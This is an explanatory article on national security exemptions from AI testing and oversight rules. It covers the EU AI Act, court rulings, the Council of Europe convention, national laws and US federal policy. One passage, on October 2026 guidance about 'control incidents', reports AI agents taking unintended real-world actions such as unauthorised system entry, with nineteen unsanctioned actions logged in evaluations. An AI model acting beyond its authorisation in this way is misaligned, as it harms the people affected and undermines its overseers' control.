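# National Security Exemptions from AI Testing and Oversight Rules, and Shared Testing with Military and Intelligence Agencies

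## AI testing rules and the agencies they leave out

A national security exemption is a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence uses of artificial intelligence (AI) from a law or policy that would otherwise apply to them. Most laws and government policies that require people to test AI systems, document them or report their failures contain one. The wording varies widely between countries, and small differences can determine whether an air force or intelligence service has to tell anyone outside the organisation how its software performs.

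An agency exempt from AI testing rules may still test its systems. Armed forces tested their equipment long before anyone regulated AI, and commanders have good reason to want software that works. The exemption determines who writes the testing standard and who can read the results.

### One triage system, two buyers

A hospital might buy software that ranks emergency patients by how soon a doctor should see them, based on the age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure a nurse enters. A bad ranking can kill a patient, so lawmakers tend to put such products in their strictest tier. The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses.

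Under a full set of civilian rules, the supplier of a hospital triage program must carry out a risk assessment before the program is used on patients, identifying who it could harm and how. For example, a program trained on records in which doctors missed heart attacks in women might miss them too. The supplier then tests the program on new cases and compares how often it ranks urgent patients too low across different groups. The results go into a technical file, along with the sources of the training data, the known weaknesses and instructions for overruling the program. A public register lists the program and its supplier, so patients and reporters can look them up. Once the program is in use, the supplier or the hospital must report incidents to a regulator, such as a patient with a burst appendix being sent to the back of the queue. The regulator can demand the file and order the supplier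 to repair or withdraw the program.

If an army buys the same program for a field hospital, a broad exemption removes all five duties for that purchase. The army's doctors may well do the risk assessment, tests and paperwork anyway, and army regulations may require them to, because those steps help the army. The register entry and the report to an outside regulator are the most likely to be dropped, since the army gains nothing from them. The regulator also loses its power to ask for the file. If the program wrongly assesses a wounded soldier, the investigators will probably work for the army that chose it.

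The supplier cannot fill the gap with the hospital's test results, because those cover car crashes, strokes and elderly patients, while a field hospital receives blast injuries in fit twenty-year-olds. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness as brittleness, meaning that performance often drops quickly when a system meets conditions outside its training data, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. The paper's examples come from weapons, such as a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, but medical software can fail in the same way.

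An evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system performs on a set of tasks, often designed to allow comparison between systems. Defence agencies more often use the term TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The triage program could pass verification in both places, since the code and the specification are identical, and still fail validation in the field hospital.

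Civilian rules are strict for hospital software but much thinner for general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and AI agents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews legal and policy texts for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and the reporting of serious incidents. It covers only jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, which excludes the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Armed forces exempted from such provisions are therefore often exempt only from non-binding recommendations.

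### Secret results and shared products

Military test results also tend to be secret. Authorised officials mark information as classified when they judge that its release would damage national security. The United States has three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in order of increasing expected damage. To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a work-related reason to see it. Even a well-qualified university statistician cannot check a classified test without a clearance.

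Secrecy about military AI causes more trouble because much AI is dual-use, meaning that one system serves both military or intelligence users and civilian ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the gap between civilian and military applications unusually small in modern AI, and US policy relies on that closeness. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum of June 2026, national security agencies are to adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for their missions. An exemption therefore often covers some uses of a product but not others. If an army finds a flaw in a commercial model, the copy that a bank uses probably has it too, and the bank may never hear of it if the finding is classified.

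### The civilian evaluation community and its changing names

The civilian evaluation community is a loose network outside the armed forces and intelligence services that tests AI systems and shares methods and results. It includes government institutes, standards bodies, universities, non-profits and companies, both those that build models and those that only test them. It does much of its work in public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives a person attempting a task. NIST's AI testing centre has also worked jointly with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

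That American centre has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans in June 2025 to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which would stay inside NIST and act as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI is still the more convenient name, and NIST's pages still use it alongside the new one.

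The third name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in their letters, press statements, websites and reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but readers should expect a government page on testing "SI systems" to be about AI in general, including products already on sale.

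Security agencies also adopted the new term. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects the government's national security systems, renamed its Artificial Intelligence Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. At the Department of Defense (since September 2025 also the Department of War), the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The office redesigned its website soon afterwards, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the leadership page listed two positions, fewer than earlier versions had disclosed. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence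 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so searches of official records from this period need to include both "AI" and "super intelligence".

### Two questions that people confuse

Exemptions concern who tests the AI that security agencies use in their own work, and under what rules. A separate question is whether the government should use those agencies' knowledge to test commercial models that anyone can buy.

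The second question arises because some of the most worrying abilities are hard for civilians to judge. A model may produce what looks like a plan for breaking into a power company's network, and the people best able to tell whether it would work may be those who break into networks for a government. There is also a case for testing the model itself. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers fix a model's capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them, so a single good test can inform many users.

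CAISI's mandate is almost entirely about this second question. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its lead role does not extend to classified evaluations. It is to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and others, and it convenes some of them in a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. None of these tasks gives CAISI authority to inspect the AI that the Pentagon or the NSA uses.

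An agency can be exempt from testing rules for its own AI systems and still lead the testing of other organizations' models. The NSA is the clearest example. Civilian testing rules largely do not cover its systems, but Executive Order 14409 gives it a leading role in testing commercial models for dangerous cyber abilities. News that the NSA is testing a new model therefore does not show how the agency tests the software its analysts rely on.

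Two US measures from one week in June 2026 show how easily oversight of companies' AI can be confused with policy on the government's own use of it. An executive order asked companies to give the government early access to advanced models, and a memorandum days later addressed the security agencies' use of AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes both as a turn towards caution, while AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leads with the memorandum's push for faster adoption. Both descriptions are defensible, since a government can examine companies' models more closely while pressing its own agencies to adopt AI faster.

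In October 2026 the NSA (2026), CAISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend, such as entering a system without authorisation. The guidance deals mainly with incidents during testing. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen cases of unsanctioned action that the UK institute recorded across ten evaluation runs. The NSA recommends the practices both to companies and to the people who protect national security systems, but they are voluntary and neither group faces a penalty for ignoring them.

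### The case for exemptions and the case against

Governments most readily justify these exemptions by the need for secrecy. A public register of military AI and published test reports would show an enemy which systems an army has and where they fail. This worry has some basis, as the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page warns that adversaries are already using and testing tools against American AI systems. But secrecy is a stronger argument for withholding results from the public than from everyone, because a security-cleared inspector from another agency could read them without publishing them.

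Governments also argue that a military that waits months for a civilian regulator's approval may face an opponent that did not wait. The June 2026 memorandum follows this reasoning. It orders faster adoption to meet "surging demand" and, as FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports, revokes Biden-era provisions that the administration regards as barriers. It also directs agencies to make sure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. Someone has to check this, which takes time whoever does it, so the speed argument is stronger against a second, outside approval than against testing itself.

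Another argument for exempting militaries is that they already have their own law. The law of armed conflict governs whom soldiers may attack and with what, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons. A consumer-protection regulator has little to add to a decision about an air strike. But a weapons review would not normally cover triage programs, translation tools or personnel software. Even for weapons, the law provides little detail on how to test AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom teaches at the US Army War College, found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. They judged that current certification procedures, which were developed for conventional systems, offer little guidance on measuring AI.

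The last reason for an exemption is that some legislatures lack the power to require outside testing. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and an American state legislature cannot set test standards for the US Army. A lawmaker in either body who favors outside testing may still write an exemption because a court would otherwise strike down the requirement. This is a sound reason for those legislatures, but it does not prevent a national parliament from writing its own rule.

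The main objection to the exemptions is that the gravest uses of AI get the least outside scrutiny. The exemption covers targeting systems, which can kill the wrong people, but not a shop's recommendation engine, which can waste a customer's money. A former US military official told Vincent that "transparency is a must" with AI so deep in the planning and execution of missions, and warned of misuse without it. The objection is strongest where an agency both chooses a system and judges its failures, as in the field hospital. It is a weaker argument for simply deleting the exemptions, because civilian scrutiny is often slight too. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined had no power to act on what it found.

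## Exclusion by purpose in the EU AI Act and similar laws

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts military and security AI according to its use, rather than listing exempt ministries or products. A defence ministry that uses AI to rank applicants for a civilian accounting job may well have to follow the Act, while a private company that analyses drone footage for an army does not have to. The same software can therefore become subject to the Act, or exempt from it, when it passes to a new user.

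The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A public body that builds an AI system for its own use is both. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that class. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, or it can serve one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, policing and border control.

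### The three clauses of Article 2(3)

The exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. Under its first clause, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' competences (the areas in which they may act) "concerning national security", whatever kind of organisation a state entrusts with the work. This repeats the limit on the EU's powers in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. A supplier can hardly use this clause to decide whether a product is excluded. A government would be more likely to invoke it in a dispute with the EU institutions, for instance if a regulator asked for the files of an intelligence programme.

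Suppliers and buyers rely on the purpose clause that follows. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The words "where and in so far" limit the exclusion to a particular supply or use, so one customer's copy of a system can be exempt while another's is not. Because the purpose must be exclusive, mixed uses remain covered by the Act. The clause applies "with or without modification", so an army's use of an unmodified commercial translation tool can be exempt. It also applies regardless of the type of entity, so it covers contractors as well as armed forces.

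The last clause deals with output from abroad. The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Suppose a company in Virginia runs an image-analysis system on its own servers and sends a European defence ministry only the finished reports. Without this clause, the company might have to comply with the Act because of the reports, even though nobody has supplied the system in the EU. The clause exempts the company as long as the ministry uses the reports exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the ministry passes them to detectives investigating a burglary, that use no longer qualifies.

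Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. This exemption applies to both civilian and military developers, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company developing one product for both armies and cities can therefore rely on it for laboratory tests but not for tests on a public street.

### Later civilian use

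Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the military exclusion mainly on the ground that international law is the more suitable framework for AI connected with lethal force. It justifies the national security exclusion on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of member states and that national rules already govern such work.

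Under the recital, the Act applies if someone uses a military system for another purpose, "temporarily or permanently", and the organisation using it that way must ensure compliance. If a supplier offers a system for both excluded and ordinary purposes from the start, the supplier must comply, although an army's use of the system remains exempt. If an army adopts a product made for civilians, the Act does not cover the army's use.

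These rules determine who pays for the testing. A supplier that names only a military purpose avoids the cost, and a police force or relief agency that later borrows the system must pay instead, often without the training data and design records needed for testing. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that many suppliers will do this. She expects companies with both civilian and national security customers to need two versions of a system, one compliant and one not, and thinks that a product for national security alone may not be profitable. Her doubt about profits is plausible, but the recital does not require two versions, since one compliant version can serve every customer.

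In February 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) confirmed that the exclusion depends on the purpose and not on the organisation. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They adopt the Court's definition of "national security" as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. The term does not cover road safety or the administration of justice.

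Under the guidelines, the Act does not apply when an intelligence agency hires a company to run live face recognition for gathering intelligence. But a company that markets the same technology to police forces and security services must comply as its provider. The Act always covers police work, including work against threats to public security. It also covers the activities of Europol and of Frontex, the EU's border agency. When a military system moves to another use, the Commission says the new user must verify compliance before that use begins, which the recital only implies.

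### Current application dates

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Regulation 2026/1744 also added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026. It did not change Article 2(3).

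If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the duties start, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Public authorities include border agencies, police forces and city governments, so this deadline is important for equipment that came from an army.

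### One camera system, four users

A company builds a video analysis system for an army. It follows people from camera to camera and compares live faces with a watch list. The face comparison makes it a remote biometric identification system, which identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by checking them against a database. The army later lends the system to border guards, the police use it at a football match, and then the company sells it to a city.

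| User | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply? | What testing falls due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army guarding a base | No | Nobody under the Act | None under the Act, only what the army and its contract require |
| Border guards, on loan | Yes, unless the use serves national security alone | The border agency | Risk assessment, accuracy and robustness tests and a conformity assessment, from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 if the guards started earlier |
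| Police at a football match | Yes | The police | A rights impact assessment before any permitted live face matching, already in force; the high-risk tests on the same dates as for the border guards |
| City | Yes | The company as provider, the city as deployer | The high-risk tests and conformity assessment before the sale, from 2 December 2027 |

An AI system sold to an army is exempt only if the company offers it solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's written material, including instructions and sales material. If the company also recommended the system to police forces in a brochure, the system would be dual-use, and the company would have to comply with the Act from the first sale.

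The Act applies to the system even during a short loan to the border guards, because border control is a civilian purpose. The agency would probably become the system's provider as well as its deployer. The European Commission notes that an organisation takes on a provider's obligations when it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The agency would have to manage risks, document the training data, test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and obtain a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor. When police or immigration authorities are the users, a public market surveillance authority fills that role.

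A government could try to avoid all this by describing the border operation as national security. That might be right for a search for armed saboteurs, but it would be hard to defend for routine checks on migrants. Vogiatzoglou cites border management as one field where critics fear that governments might stretch the term. The government could also delay the tests, because if the guards start using the system in November 2027 and don't change its design, they have until August 2030 to comply.

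The Act's ban on police use of live face recognition in publicly accessible spaces covers the football match, because a stadium counts as such a space even though spectators need tickets. The ban has three exceptions: targeted searches for missing people or victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or an imminent terrorist attack, and searching for suspects in listed serious offences. A watch list of fans with stadium bans fits none of them. Where an exception applies, the police need a national law that permits the use, an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. They must also notify regulators of each use.

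None of those conditions is an accuracy test. Until December 2027, a judge can authorise live face matching with a system that the Act does not yet require anyone to test. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. If the police switch off the face matching and only count the crowd, the ban does not apply and the high-risk duties may not either. An intelligence service could use the same cameras to match faces in the same crowd, gathering intelligence on a terrorist cell, and remain outside the Act.

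When the company sells the system to the city, it supplies it for a civilian purpose and takes on a provider's full duties. The city cannot avoid them by calling its first months of use a trial. The Commission gives the example of a municipality that recruits volunteers to test face recognition in the streets during carnival. That trial must comply in full unless it takes place in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test programme) or under the Act's special rules for real-world testing.

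The 2026 amendments do not fully settle this case. According to the European Parliament and Council, the relief for older systems covers a whole type and model once one unit is lawfully on the market or in service. The company might argue that the unit it delivered to the army years earlier was that first unit, so every later copy gets the same relief. This argument looks weak because the army's unit was never subject to the Act, but the wording does not rule it out.

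Critics also doubt that a late assessment can be adequate. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, says that by the time a military system reaches civilians, regulators cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the models. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that such systems have had no checks, saying that procurement and certification standards for defence equipment are mandatory in practice. Both can be right, because an army's certificate may show that the camera system works at a desert base at night without showing how often it mistakes one shopper for another, which the city's assessor needs to know. The assessor may also be unable to see classified training data.

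It is unclear how often military AI is later used for civilian purposes. Besliu describes two projects, one of €18 million and one of €13.5 million, that received money from the European Defence Fund and involve companies with both military and civilian products. One of the companies, Hensoldt, said that nobody had used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to the funded systems after a project ends, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that civilian use is rare.

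### General-purpose models with a defence ministry as customer

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply to the company that provides the model, whoever its customers are. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and its *General FAQ*, every provider must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must do more, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

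If a defence ministry buys access to a model that is already on the EU market, the provider still has these duties, because the exemption covers the ministry's own system but not the underlying model. The ministry benefits from the provider's required evaluations, though these test the model rather than the ministry's use of it. Incidents are harder to address because a provider might never learn that its model failed inside a classified system, or might learn of it under a contract that forbids disclosure. The Act has no specific rule for either case.

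The purpose clause in Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", as does the clause on foreign output, while the exemptions for scientific research and pre-market development elsewhere in Article 2 cover "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the purpose clause therefore does not exempt a general-purpose model made only for a defence ministry. The ministry could still rely on the clause about national competences. It could also argue that a model it trained for itself was never placed on the market, the point at which the duties begin.

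That second argument is weaker for a contractor that builds a command system on its own large model and delivers it to the ministry. The European Commission counts a model as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system that it supplies or puts into service. The exception covers models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided they affect nobody's rights and carry no systemic risk. A frontier model inside a military command system would be unlikely to meet those conditions. The Act's wording therefore suggests that it exempts the finished system but regulates its main component, which would be an odd result.

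### How the exclusion grew

The exclusion in the Commission's original 2021 proposal was much shorter. It covered AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. Later that year, Slovenia proposed a compromise text that added "or national security". Slovenia then chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws. The final version added "defence", covered unmodified products and extended the exclusion to every type of entity. It also narrowed the exclusion by adding the words "where and in so far", which prevent one military use from exempting a product's other uses.

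Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* drew on internal negotiating documents and attributed this and other loopholes partly to secret lobbying by France and several other governments. According to Vogiatzoglou, the Council had tried to put almost identical wording into a proposed electronic privacy regulation in 2021, after court defeats over surveillance laws. That proposal never became law.

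The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group based in The Hague, set out the main objections in its paper *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which seven other organisations endorsed. ECNL pointed out that the EU treaties do not define "military purposes". It asked, for example, whether an army on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission could use face and emotion recognition without being covered by the Act. On national security, it cited Pegasus, spyware that its maker nominally sold for national security and that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement, with human rights violations around the world. ECNL concluded that nobody can identify in advance a technology that will be used only for national security.

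ECNL proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It opposed any blanket exemption for national security and would have allowed only exemptions that a government could show to be necessary and proportionate. It argued that governments had little to fear from the Act, because it mostly requires systems to be accurate, robust and secure and to work as specified. This is a persuasive argument for testing, since an intelligence service has no interest in software that fails. It is a weaker argument for applying the Act's bans, which would have stopped some operations. ECNL's paper warned that governments could revive banned surveillance systems in the name of national security, and this freedom was part of what governments wanted to keep.

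Legislators kept the exemption despite objections. More than 60 organisations had asked them to reject the blanket exemption in an open letter that Liberties helped to coordinate. *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, an ECNL opinion piece in EUobserver, objected that "national security" has no strict, agreed definition. After the European Parliament approved the Act in 2024, ECNL listed the exemption among five fundamental flaws, Computer Weekly reported.

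### Whether EU case law narrows the exclusion

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided two disputes about telephone and internet records. *Privacy International* concerned British legislation that let the authorities make telecom companies hand over traffic and location data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. The Court rejected governments' argument that these measures lay outside EU law because they served national security. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights later summarised the British ruling as finding that the legislation fell within the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications.

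According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law forbids states to order general and indiscriminate transfer or storage of these data, even to protect national security. A state that faces a serious threat may do more, such as order storage for a limited time. For AI, the Court's reasoning matters more than the result. The Court held that a national security aim does not by itself free a state from EU law, and that whether the directive applies depends on who handles the data. The directive does not apply if an agency intercepts messages with its own equipment, but it does if the state obliges companies to do the work.

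Applying that distinction to AI would shrink the exclusion considerably, because security agencies buy much of their AI from companies. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) interprets the rulings as limiting the treaty's national security exemption to the activities of intelligence agencies themselves. Vogiatzoglou concludes that Article 2(3) arguably contradicts the case law because the article covers every type of entity. She ranks the case law above the Act.

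The reply is that the Court was interpreting a differently worded law. The 2002 directive excludes "activities of the State" in the security field and mainly governs the conduct of telecom companies, while the AI Act excludes a purpose, whoever pursues it. The Court has itself treated this difference as important. In 2006 it held that airlines' transfers of passenger records to the United States fell outside the EU's 1995 data protection directive. In the 2020 judgments it explained that the 1995 directive had excluded security-related processing in general terms, regardless of who carried it out. Article 2(3) of the AI Act is much closer to that wording. The facts also differ, since a company that chooses to sell software to an agency is not being ordered to hand over its customers' data.

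The reply seems stronger on contractors. A legislature may normally leave a field unregulated, and a challenger would have to show that doing so breached the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court has more room to interpret "national security" and "exclusively". It already distinguishes a threat to national security, which must be serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of crime and unrest. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply such a test to a product on the day of its sale, but a court could apply it to a particular use, such as a camera network that a government had called a security measure for five years without naming a threat.

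EU data protection rules can still apply to a security agency's AI project that the AI Act does not cover, if companies or police forces first collected the personal data. Those rules limit what data the agency may feed into a system, but do much less to establish whether the system works.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, requires states to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, where appropriate, to require testing before a system's first use. Article 3 sets different rules for security and for defence.

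Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. The exemption comes with the understanding that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) offers no choice and sets no conditions. It reads in full: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This follows the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work.

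If an intelligence service ran the camera system, Article 3(2) would let its government skip the AI convention's risk and testing provisions, on the understanding that the service respected human rights law. If the army ran the same system for national defence, the convention would not apply at all under Article 3(4). The army would still be subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security, so Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's security exemption particularly hard to justify. But the human rights convention gives people rights against the state and does not provide for software testing, so the understanding in Article 3(2) is a poor substitute for the risk and testing provisions.

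### National statutes

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also excludes AI by purpose, but its wording is narrower than the EU's. Article 4(2) exempts AI only if it is developed and used solely for national defence or national security and a presidential decree specifies it. The EU Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, whatever it was developed for. On a plain reading of the Korean text, a commercial translation tool bought by the army does not qualify, because it was not developed solely for defence. The decree requirement also means the government must publicly describe what it exempts.

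Article 6 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 excludes from the law national security and defence activities by particular bodies, including the intelligence services, the armed forces and the national cybersecurity agency. A ministry outside the list would have difficulty claiming the exemption merely by calling its project a security measure. Excluded activities must still respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the constitution.

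Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, based its exclusion on control rather than purpose. It would have exempted any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Payroll software under the defence minister's control would have been exempt, even though it has nothing to do with fighting. Such a rule is easy to apply because officials need only check who is in charge. United States rules rely heavily on a different test, the legal category to which a computer system belongs.

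There is no reliable count of countries with such clauses. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, ranging from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, using data up to 30 July 2026. They report that exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the sample, but give no number. They also found that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Exclusion by purpose suits laws that restrict uses, because regulators already have to ask what a system is for. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose when its developer trains it.

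Schwab and colleagues deliberately excluded defence and national security instruments from their dataset, so the study's figures describe only civilian AI. For civilian AI, they recorded the absence of a rule as a finding after a researcher had completed a predefined search and an outside expert had reviewed the results. This method fails for defence because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, and a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from one that does not exist. Any count of defence rules would have been too low by an unknown amount.

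## Exclusion by system in United States rules

The main US policy on the government's own use of AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. M-25-21 covers AI across the executive branch, except where the AI is a component of a type of computer system called a "national security system". An agency that runs the same commercial model on two networks may therefore have to test it under the policy on only one of them.

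### What counts as a national security system

The definition comes from a 2014 law on the security of government computers. Congress used it to decide who protects which systems, not who tests AI. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, an information system qualifies if its function, operation or use involves intelligence work, making or breaking codes for national security, the command and control of troops, or essential components of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". Systems that contractors run for an agency can qualify too.

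A system also qualifies as a national security system if the agency protects it at all times under the procedures for information classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, even if its function is unrelated to fighting or spying. A State Department program that searches classified cables about trade talks therefore qualifies. It would have a much weaker claim to exemption under the EU AI Act, which bases the exemption on a system's purpose.

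Congress made an exception for "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. These systems cannot qualify on the ground that they are critical to a mission, so the Army cannot argue that payroll is critical because soldiers need to be paid. The exception does not apply to the secrecy ground, so a payroll program that runs entirely on a classified network still qualifies.

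The secrecy ground also lets an agency take an ordinary tool outside M-25-21 by moving it to a classified network. The agency may have good reasons for the move, such as connecting the tool to secret records, but the tool still does the same work and makes the same errors.

### A targeting tool, a translation model and a payroll chatbot

On a plain reading of the statute, a tool that picks out possible targets in drone video for a commander qualifies as a national security system on several grounds, so M-25-21 does not apply to it. The tool involves command and control of military forces, it may be an integral part of a weapon if it feeds data to a missile's guidance system, and the Army would almost certainly run it on a classified network. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact still includes attacks that could cause significant injury to people, but that entry covers little because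 military weapon systems are outside the policy.

An intelligence agency's translation model qualifies for the exclusion when analysts use it on intercepted calls, because that is an intelligence activity. It qualifies even though a mistranslation could put a caller under suspicion of terrorism. If the agency's property office uses a copy on an unclassified network to read the lease of a building abroad, that copy probably doesn't qualify. The agency still doesn't have to test it, because M-25-21 separately excuses the intelligence agencies from its testing and risk rules and only encourages them to comply. An immigration office, by contrast, would have to test a model that translates asylum seekers' statements, because OMB presumes that translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision.

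A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay on an unclassified network is not a national security system, so M-25-21 applies to it. Whether the Army must test the chatbot depends on whether its use is high-impact. Telling a sergeant the date of the next payday is not, but deciding that the sergeant is not owed a housing allowance probably is. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes decisions on pay in "Federal employment", a term that fits the Army's civilian staff better than its soldiers. However, the general definition of high-impact use also covers significant effects on a person's access to housing and other programs.

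Real systems are harder to classify than these simple examples because they mix functions. The agency that owns a system makes the first judgement about its category. After the Biden administration issued rules for both national security systems and other systems in 2024, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wrote in Just Security that outsiders did not know which programs fell under which rules.

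Officials have also had trouble deciding which systems count as national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity directive issued on 12 June, ordered a working group to determine which civilian agencies' systems qualify. It also requires every agency to keep a yearly inventory of its national security systems and make it available to the director of the NSA, but not to the public. For cybersecurity purposes, it widens the category to include more Pentagon and intelligence systems, which the 2014 law describes elsewhere. M-25-21 still uses the narrower definition.

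### What M-25-21 requires of other federal AI

A use of AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use remains high-impact even if a person approves each decision. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met minimum practices, and an agency must stop any use that does not meet them.

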